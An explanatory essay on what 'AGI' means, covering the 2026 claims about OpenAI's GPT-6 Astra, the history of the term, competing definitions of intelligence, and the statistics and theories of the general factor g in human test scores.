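# General intelligence and what the term AGI refers to

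## Where the term AGI came from and what it is used to claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly the range of abilities a person has. A chess program can only play chess, but a person can also cook, do the accounts and learn a new job in a few months. Several AI companies say their goal is to build AGI. Researchers disagree about what the term means beyond this rough definition, and they did so publicly in September 2026.

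On 3 September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

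Neither man's statement contained a definition of AGI, a test for it or a standard of evidence, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) did attribute to Brockman one of OpenAI's own descriptions, systems "generally smarter than humans", but the phrase is vague. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans it referred to and what the systems were smarter at. Brockman told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that people have their own definitions of AGI and that it is "almost this blurry thing".

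Other researchers objected quickly. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions", a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, instead holds that AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Joscha Bach, one of the field's early figures, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. Testing could settle Walsh's doubt, which is about what Astra can do, but Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree about every test result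 and still disagree about what the term AGI means.

Huang had an obvious motive for making the claim, since Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. The Next Web points this out and rightly adds that it does not make the claim false. To judge whether the claim is true, we need to know what it means, which the history of the term AGI partly clarifies.

### The history of the term

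The first known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that no country could safely stay out of. He was worried about a war economy that could run without people, and he defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" with that in mind. Such systems would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that otherwise needs a human mind.

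For Gubrud, a machine qualified if it could replace people in running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. It did not need to be conscious or work like a brain. He also expected real systems to take odd forms and bypass human equivalence. If he was right, there may never be a time when a machine is simply level with a person.

Few people noticed the phrase, and the term in use today has a separate origin. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", about attempts to build machines with broad, human-level abilities. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalled that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came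 out under that title in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001 and says that he did not know of Gubrud's paper.

Goertzel was never in love with the name. He chose it partly because the alternatives were worse. "Real AI" implied that everyone else's AI was fake. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI", but its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a silly thing to call Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Philosophers had also taken "strong AI" already, for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. In favour of "AGI", Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Against it, he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, because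 each will handle some kinds of problem better than others, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. So the man who spread the term had doubts about two of its three words from early on. (He had doubts about "artificial" as well.)

The book's own definition, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, differs considerably from Gubrud's. It requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. It does not compare the system with human beings. A machine with the competence of a bright ten-year-old might therefore meet this definition but fall far short of Gubrud's, while a machine that could staff every factory and command post but had no understanding of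 itself might meet only Gubrud's. Burnell and colleagues present the two definitions as stages in one history, and they omit the words "industrial or military" when quoting Gubrud, which makes the definitions look more similar than they are.

For some years the term served mainly as a shared name for researchers who wanted to build thinking machines. Musser quotes Goertzel as saying that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building them was taken for "a nutcase". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel described a workshop he ran with a colleague, Bruce Klein, in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. There he realised how many researchers had been working on such projects in private for fear of their reputations. An annual conference followed from 2008, and Goertzel deliberately kept it open to every approach because earlier discussions of human-level AI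 had tended to tie the goal to one favourite method. This was a sensible way to build a community, but it also meant that people could join without agreeing on a theory of what they were trying to build.

Companies later adopted the term for other purposes. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is much closer to Gubrud's idea of replacement than to anything in the 2007 book. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also included terms that reaching AGI would trigger. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, journalists asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he answered that the term no longer had this contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine far above the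 human level, while others are really asking whether the machine is conscious, a question Gubrud had explicitly set aside.

### Narrow and general

Through all these changes, "general" has fairly consistently been meant to distinguish AGI from narrow AI, which is built for one task or a small family of tasks. This distinction is about breadth, which is separate from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but very narrow. Agüera y Arcas gives the first large language models as an example of systems that were general despite being barely articulate.

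His example also exposes an ambiguity in the word "narrow", which can describe what a system was built for or what it can do. Deep Blue was narrow in both senses, so nobody had to specify which they meant, but with language models people do. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It learns through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better. Its basic training task is prediction alone, so in one sense it is a specialist like Deep Blue, yet people can ask it for a recipe, a proof or a letter. Agüera y Arcas argues that this task is special because predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. Human beings do not seem to work this way, since some people who lose language through brain damage can still do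 mathematics or play chess. Most of the current argument concerns what a system can do.

### How researchers test for breadth

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it observes and acts on. When someone plays a video game, the player is the agent and the game is the environment. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman emphasized at Astra's launch, puts an agent into unfamiliar game-like environments with no written instructions, and the agent must work out the goal.

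A task distribution is a set of tasks together with how much each one counts, and these weights can greatly change a system's average score. Suppose a system solves every mathematics problem but can do no housework. It scores 90% if mathematics counts for nine tenths of the total and housework for the rest, but only 10% if those weights are swapped. Anyone who calls a system "general" because of its average score has relied on some such weighting, often without stating it.

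A human baseline consists of the scores that a stated sample of people get on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A sample of professors, or one that included small children, would produce a very different baseline, so "human-level" means little unless the sample is specified.

The last of these is the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Burnell and colleagues think evaluators should test the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people will use. They admit that this has an awkward consequence, which they compare to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when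 handed a calculator.

### Three jobs for a definition

The people in the September dispute were using definitions for different purposes, so better tests would not have settled it. Philosophers call a definition lexical if it describes how people use a word, as a dictionary does. A stipulative definition sets a meaning for some practical purpose, as a law does when it fixes adulthood at eighteen. A real definition is an attempt to state what a thing really is, as when chemists identified gold as the element with 79 protons in its nucleus.

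A definition that reports usage is wrong if people don't use the term that way. A stipulated definition can't be wrong, but it can be useless. A real definition, which tries to say what a thing is, fails if there is no single thing to define, as with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals that look alike.

Huang's claim in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved relied on a stipulated definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and offered that as the meaning of AGI. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, noting that Fridman "didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). Few AI researchers would accept this threshold, but once it is set, whether a system has passed it is a matter of fact, and the evidence did not support Huang's claim. In September, the technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg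 (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that until someone sees one "it's a hypothetical". Huang's September post used the term AGI again but did not mention the billion dollars, so he may have been making a different claim.

Brockman came closer to describing how people use the term. He told Stratechery that somewhere around Astra, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold." That prediction depends on what people count as AGI as much as on what the machine can do, so the natural way to check it would be a survey.

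Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". That complaint makes sense only if there is a scientific question whose answer neither executives nor the public can decide. Forrester objects that Marcus has been changing definitions too, because he helped to write one and then fell back on a list of ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The criticism of Marcus is fair, but it doesn't affect his point about Huang.

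Burnell and colleagues offer a better way to treat AGI scientifically. They list ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of them will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. This hypothesis is falsifiable, unlike the claim that "AGI has arrived".

These three uses of the term are easy to confuse. A company can show that its system passes a stipulated test, and the public may conclude that the system now has whatever kind of intelligence humans have. Johnson was addressing this confusion when she told Information Age that a high benchmark score cannot by itself show that a system has "crossed into a fundamentally different category of intelligence".

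Whether there is a category of AGI for systems to cross into depends partly on whether intelligence is one quantity, which a system can have more or less of, or several things under one name, as jade is two different minerals. It also depends on whether any intelligence can be general, since Goertzel concedes that every real system will be better at some problems than others. If none can, "general" has to mean "general enough", and someone has to say for what. Even if intelligence is one quantity and can be general, "AGI" may not name a definite target that engineers could hit or miss regardless of what anyone called it. Walsh suspects that the "general" in AGI means there will never be a single test. If intelligence turns out to be a collection of loosely connected abilities, a machine could be far ahead of people on most of them and behind on the rest, and the only answer to whether AGI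 had arrived would be a list of how the machine compared on each ability.

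## Rival definitions of intelligence in psychology and AI

Psychologists were arguing about whether intelligence is one thing or several long before AI existed. Their definitions mostly came from work on tests for people. AI researchers later wrote definitions to describe what they were trying to build. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter gathered about 70 definitions, half from psychologists, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). Many use the same words, such as "learn", "adapt" and "goal", but they differ widely when applied to anything other than a human adult.

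### What psychologists have meant

The first modern intelligence test was a tool for identifying children with learning difficulties. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), its creator, the French psychologist Alfred Binet, wrote that intelligence had one "fundamental faculty", judgment. He also called it "good sense, practical sense, initiative, the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances", and wrote that the other intellectual faculties seemed to matter little in comparison.

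David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard ones, kept this practical emphasis. According to Pearson's *David Wechsler, PhD*, he defined intelligence as a person's "global capacity" to "act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment", and believed personality contributed to it. The British psychologist Cyril Burt disagreed about personality, and tried to rule out the effects of zeal and hard work when he measured a child's intelligence.

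In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what the tests test." He meant this as a cautious starting point. People who repeat a test get roughly the same score, and they rank in roughly the same order on a different test, so the tests evidently measure something. Boring compared it to power in physics, the amount of work a machine does in a given time, and he thought of special abilities such as arithmetic as machines that run on that power. He knew of competent army surgeons with low scores, and inferred that they had taken longer to acquire their skill. The weakness of his definition is that it leaves no way for an accepted test to be wrong.

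In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading psychologists to define intelligence. Lewis Terman answered "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", Walter Dearborn "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and Herbert Woodrow "the capacity to acquire capacity". In 1986 Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked about two dozen new experts the same question, and they also disagreed. Sternberg later remarked that, "viewed narrowly", there seemed to be almost as many definitions as experts.

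The closest thing to an agreed definition came in December 1994, during a public dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and class in America. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 academics, who could sign it but not revise it. Of the 100 who answered in time, 52 signed. Only seven of the others said that it did not represent the mainstream, and four rejected the idea of general intelligence. The count is good evidence that many specialists found her wording acceptable, but the definition is loose because it introduces its list of abilities with "among other things".

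### One intelligence or several

Howard Gardner's *Frames of Mind* (1983) describes multiple intelligences, defining each as "the ability to solve problems, or to create products" that people value "within one or more cultural settings". He listed seven: linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). Sternberg proposed three abilities in 1985, which *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) summarises as analytical, creative and practical. He later preferred the term "successful intelligence", meaning "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", such as good grades or a career in basketball.

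People who can still do mathematics or play chess after losing language provide some support for Gardner, because they show that one ability can survive the loss of another. But most people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which would be surprising if each test drew on a separate intelligence. The usual tests hardly measure music or bodily skill, however, so this objection is much stronger against separating language from logic than against Gardner's whole list. Sternberg's three-part theory has fared worse, and Legg and Hutter (2007) report in *Universal Intelligence* that Sternberg himself now considers it outdated.

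The disagreement is partly about what to call an "intelligence". Gottfredson accepts that special talents matter, sometimes decisively, but says they help with a narrower range of tasks than general intelligence does. She adds that some scholars choose to call these talents "intelligences". A popular compromise puts a general ability at the top of a hierarchy and more specialised abilities below it, so a person can be bright overall and also unusually musical.

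### What AI researchers have meant

The founders of AI needed a definition that a machine could meet. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that a generally intelligent system could, in any real situation, produce behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and "adaptive to the demands of the environment", "within some limits of speed and complexity". Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems". John McCarthy called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that many animals and some machines have it to some degree.

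Minsky's definition depends on which problems count as hard. If they are the ones that only a human mind can solve, a problem stops counting as hard as soon as a computer solves it, and AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet". Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, makes this objection in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and proposes a definition that does not mention particular problems. Under his definition, an information-processing system is intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

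"Insufficient" is a strong condition. The system has fixed memory and speed, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment with deadlines attached. It therefore cannot rely on a ready-made procedure or check every possibility, and has to do its best with what it has learned so far. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", which is instinct in animals and ordinary computation in computers, so a program that sorts a list perfectly every time has no intelligence by his definition.

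Legg and Hutter found three recurring features in the definitions they collected. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They also turned it into a formula, which a later section explains. The definition omits learning and reasoning because they count only as means to success.

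Definitions of intelligence do share common ground, but the method used in *Universal Intelligence* makes it look larger than it is. The paper derives its own definition from ten others, chosen because they seemed to share a perspective. The full collection also includes Boring's definition, which mentions no goal, and a 1921 answer that only lists faculties, from sensation to reasoning.

### Where the definitions part ways

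An adult can do far more than a young child, but the child may be better at learning new things. Which of them is more intelligent depends on whether we mean present performance or the ability to learn. Most standard tests measure what someone can do at the time, and Legg and Hutter point out that this can give a misleading result for a person who learns well but has had little schooling. They treat intelligence as the ability to learn quickly, because someone may solve a problem at once through experience alone, or eventually through blind trial and error.

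Wang explains that performance tests work tolerably well for people because people are born with similar abilities, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. This inference fails for a computer, because its makers can design or train it for the test and it may be unable to learn anything else. *Defining Intelligence*, which predates the models of 2026, similarly concluded that the evidence pointed more to "artificial achievement and expertise" than to artificial intelligence.

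A second disagreement is about whether intelligence depends only on behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block says this machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would answer as well as a person. Nobody could build it, because if a person could make just 1,000 different remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would need 10^60 entries, more than there are atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

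The intelligence in the machine's answers belongs to the programmers. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until we learn that he copies each one's moves against the other. Block accepts that a machine built by people could be intelligent in its own right if it had its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he does not require it to work like a human brain. He rules out one kind of inner process, but admits that he cannot say exactly what richer kind is needed.

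Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether a system uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues against Block that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence. Block's example is still the clearest case of sensible behaviour without intelligence.

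Some definitions also make sense only relative to human beings. An IQ score originally compared a child's performance with the norm for each age, so a ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. A modern score shows where a person stands in a population whose average is set at 100. Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure for machines instead, because some machines may be many times better than others and the population of machines changes every year. Wang argues that a definition must still apply to normal human beings, or it would be about something other than intelligence.

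The last disagreement is over whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on time and computing power. Newell and Simon mention such limits, and Wang makes them central. Legg and Hutter consider them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real system has limits, there is no need to say so, and that we do not normally judge intelligence relative to resources. A rat that could think as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people do not usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

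### Five hard cases

The table applies five of the definitions to a pocket calculator, a chess engine such as Deep Blue, a lookup table like Block's but large enough to cover any task, a newborn baby and an octopus. Most of these verdicts follow from the definitions' wording, and the authors did not state them.

| Definition | Calculator | Chess engine | Lookup table | Newborn | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
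| Boring: what the tests test | No valid score | No valid score | Top score | No valid score | No valid score |
| Gardner: solving problems a culture values | Yes, in one field | Yes, in one field | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Minsky: solving hard problems | Yes, if sums are hard | Yes | Yes | No | A little |
| Legg and Hutter: goals in many environments | Almost none | Very little | Very high | Low at first | Some |
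| Wang: adapting with too little knowledge and resources | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Boring's definition works least well beyond the people the tests were designed for. He wrote that the tests become fairly accurate only at about the age of five, and that a maze is not an intelligence test for an animal until someone shows that the two are related. That leaves only the lookup table with a score, since it would get every answer right. Under Gardner's wording, a calculator has a little logical-mathematical intelligence because people value correct sums, while an octopus that learns to open a jar to get food has none because it belongs to no culture. Gardner was writing about people, and this odd result is a reason not to apply his definition to machines and animals.

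Legg and Hutter's definition rightly gives the calculator and the chess engine low scores, because each succeeds in only one kind of environment. The newborn's score depends on how long the test lasts, because a baby can do very little at first but will learn a language within a few years. The definition would count the lookup table as intelligent if it performed well across many environments, a verdict most people would reject.

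Wang's definition classifies the lookup table correctly. Deep Blue fails his condition of openness because nobody can give it a new kind of task, although it does work against the clock and cannot examine every line of play. The weakness of his definition is that it only requires a system to try to adapt. A system that keeps adjusting to its past experience counts as adaptive even if the future turns out differently and every adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when we call an animal or a human expert intelligent. This seems right, and it would bring Wang's definition somewhat closer to Legg and Hutter's.

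### One concept or several

Legg and Hutter believe that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing. Wang thinks they describe different things. In his view, copying the brain, imitating human behaviour and solving useful problems are separate goals, and progress towards one need not be progress towards the others. He compares the definitions to the views of Mount Lu in a poem by Su Shi, where the mountain looks like a range from one position and a cliff from another. He rejects the comparison with blind men who each feel one part of an elephant, because the men could combine what they felt into a description of the whole animal.

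Wang is right about many of the pairs. Psychologists want to explain how people differ, so they have no reason to mention what all people share, such as having limited time. Block uses "intelligent" to mean roughly that a thing has thought or reason at all, regardless of how much it has compared with others. Someone could use Gottfredson's definition to compare schoolchildren and Block's to decide whether a machine thinks, without contradiction.

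Legg and Hutter's definition competes with Wang's because each is meant to cover people, animals and machines. Tests could not decide between them, since both sides could agree about everything the lookup table does. Wang proposes judging definitions by their closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, simplicity and the amount of useful research they lead to. He grants that Legg and Hutter's definition does very well on exactness and simplicity, and acknowledges that researchers will weigh the four criteria differently. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still seeks a single definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI, and criticises existing definitions as too centred on human beings.

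A machine that could do nearly every human job, but whose skills never changed after it was built, would be highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition and have no intelligence by Wang's. Supporters of the two definitions would therefore disagree about whether it was an AGI, even if they agreed on what "general" means.

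## The general factor in human test scores

The main evidence that human intelligence is a single quantity is a pattern in people's test scores. The English psychologist Charles Spearman described it in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He collected examination results from a preparatory school that mostly trained boys for Harrow, and tested how well the boys could tell apart notes of almost the same pitch. He then calculated the correlations between the scores. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps to predict the other. A negative correlation means people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

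Every correlation in Spearman's table was positive. Marks in classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French and at 0.70 with marks in mathematics. More surprisingly, marks in classics also correlated at 0.66 with the ability to tell notes apart, and musical talent correlated at 0.51 with mathematics. The figures for pitch and music come from only 22 boys, but according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), psychologists have since found the same pattern of positive correlations, which they call the positive manifold, across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

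Spearman also noticed a fixed order among the school subjects. Classics correlated most highly with the others, followed by French, English and mathematics. He concluded that they all drew, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He declined to discuss what this function was, and wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted it as a general principle. Psychologists now call it the general factor, or g, and much of the later argument has been about whether it is one function or a group of functions.

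### How factor analysis finds g

Factor analysis is a family of methods for describing many correlated measurements with a smaller number of "factors". Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and each test correlates at 0.5 with every other. We first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) of 1, which makes the total variance 4.

The simplest method is to find the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. Here the tests are interchangeable, so each gets a weight of ½. To find the variance of the sum, we add 1 for each of the four tests and 0.5 for each of the twelve pairs of different tests (counting A with B and B with A separately). That makes 10, which we multiply by ½ ×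 ½ to get 2.5. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and it accounts for 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%.

A slightly different method treats each score as the sum of two parts: a common factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, and a remainder unrelated to the other tests. Two tests then correlate only because both contain the common factor, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. If the correlation is 0.5 and the loadings are equal, each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71. The square of the loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 50%. The principal component accounts for 62.5% because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

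In real sets of tests, called batteries, g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which reports a similar factor across AI models, gives 40–50% for people. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), puts the usual figure closer to a third. The choice of method may explain part of the disagreement, as it does in the example. By any of these estimates, g leaves much of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

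### Broad and narrow abilities

In Spearman's original model, different tests shared only one general factor, g. The model failed because some tests correlate more strongly with each other than g alone would predict. *What Is IQ?* (Kovacs and Conway, 2019) gives the example of vocabulary and reading comprehension, which correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation, the ability to picture an object turned around. Researchers therefore extract a factor for each cluster of tests, and then extract g from the correlations among those factors.

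The best-known result is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. One of them, John Carroll, re-analysed more than 460 sets of test data. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) describes the theory's three levels: over 100 narrow abilities at the bottom, nine broad abilities above them, and g at the top. The broad abilities include processing speed, short-term memory, visuospatial ability and crystallised intelligence, which is roughly what a person has learned. The list of abilities is open to revision, and some researchers have used it to build scores for AGI.

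One broad ability is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems for which earlier learning is little help. Kovacs and Conway report that fluid reasoning is almost impossible to distinguish statistically from g. This could mean that g is a capacity for reasoning, or that reasoning tests happen to draw on whatever most other tests draw on. John Horn, whose name the theory carries, rejected its top level, the general factor, and called it a hodgepodge of distinct abilities.

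### The same correlations without a common cause

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear where no single cause exists. In his model, the mind contains many small independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. He left open what a bond was, so it might be a gene, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought.

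Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, each varying from person to person with a variance of 1, and each test score is the sum of 500 of them. The variance of a score is then 500. Any two tests will share about 250 bonds, because about half of the bonds in the first test will also be in the second. Their correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of a score, 250/500, or 0.5. In general, two tests that draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds have an expected correlation of √(p₁p₂) (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

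Four such tests produce the same table of correlations as the earlier example, so factor analysis again finds a principal component with 62.5% of the variance and loadings of about 0.71. Yet all four tests share only about one bond in sixteen, and ten tests would share, on average, only about one of the thousand bonds.

Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and 11 tests that each drew on a random selection of those abilities. Only three abilities contributed to every test, but a single factor described 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times, the factor described 29% of the variance on average, which is still close to the figures for real test batteries.

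g as a statistic therefore doesn't settle what produces it. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds that no statistical test can tell them apart, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

Tredoux replies that Thomson only divided g into pieces. Any bond can help with any test, so each bond is a small piece of general ability, and a person with many strong bonds will do well at everything. This is a fair point about the bonds' combined effect, but the two models still differ on the effect of an intervention. If g is one cause, strengthening it would improve performance on every test, whereas strengthening one of Thomson's thousand bonds would make almost no difference to any of them.

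### What might produce the correlations

Spearman later suggested that the single cause was a kind of mental energy. Other candidates are the speed at which the brain processes information, the efficiency of its neurons, and working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Any one of these could explain the positive manifold if every task depended on it and people differed in it. There is ample evidence that such things matter, but van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues pointed out in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006) that none of them had been generally accepted as the single cause.

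Much current research nevertheless takes g for granted. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) removes g to study the genetics of what is left in each test. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (2026) calls g "largely undisputed" and cites genetic research as part of the reason. However, genetic influence is weak evidence for a single cause. As Shalizi points out, height and blood fat levels are both heritable, so their sum would also be heritable, but it would still be meaningless.

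Thomson's sampling theory has the advantage that some overlap between tests is hard to avoid. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that nobody seems able to build a test that measures only one thing. But van der Maas and colleagues list several objections by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate more strongly than related ones do. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare the rest, although losing shared bonds should weaken many abilities at once. Shalizi adds that the model fits a single factor too well, because real batteries fail the check that his imaginary one passed.

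Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, builds on Thomson's model by proposing that most tests share executive processes, such as the ones that keep a person's attention on the task. A verbal test also needs verbal processes, and a spatial test needs spatial ones. Thomson added up the contributions of his bonds, but Kovacs and Conway treat the executive processes as a bottleneck. Someone who loses track of half the questions will get many of them wrong however large their vocabulary is. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another of the same kind, but nothing can make up for a weak executive process.

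The bottleneck would explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high scores. Weak executive processes hold a person back on every test, but once they are strong enough, results depend mostly on specific abilities. It would also explain why people's worst performances predict g better than their best ones, and why repeating a list of digits backwards is more closely related to g than repeating it forwards. Kovacs and Conway predicted that correlations between working-memory tests would also weaken as ability rose, and that correlations between tests of simple short-term memory would weaken less. Later data supported both predictions. Kovacs and Conway concede that the theory still describes the executive processes only in broad terms.

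Mutualism, the theory of van der Maas and colleagues, explains the correlations by how abilities develop. They compare the mind to a lake. In a good lake the water is clear and there are many kinds of plants and fish, and these things go together because each helps to sustain the others, without any single quantity of "lake quality" behind them. In a child, better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. Their equation for the growth of each ability is:

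dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it grow, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first term slows growth as the ability nears its limit, and the second adds the help from the others. When growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. If four abilities have independent limits with equal variance and every M is 0.16, their final levels correlate at almost exactly 0.5, which reproduces the table from the worked example for a third time.

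Unlike correlations from a single day, measurements of growth can test the theory of mutualism. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Rogier Kievit and colleagues used data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a single general factor did. Kievit, Hofman and Nation found the same in 227 children aged six to eight in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019), and used a simulation to check that data of this kind could have favoured a rival theory.

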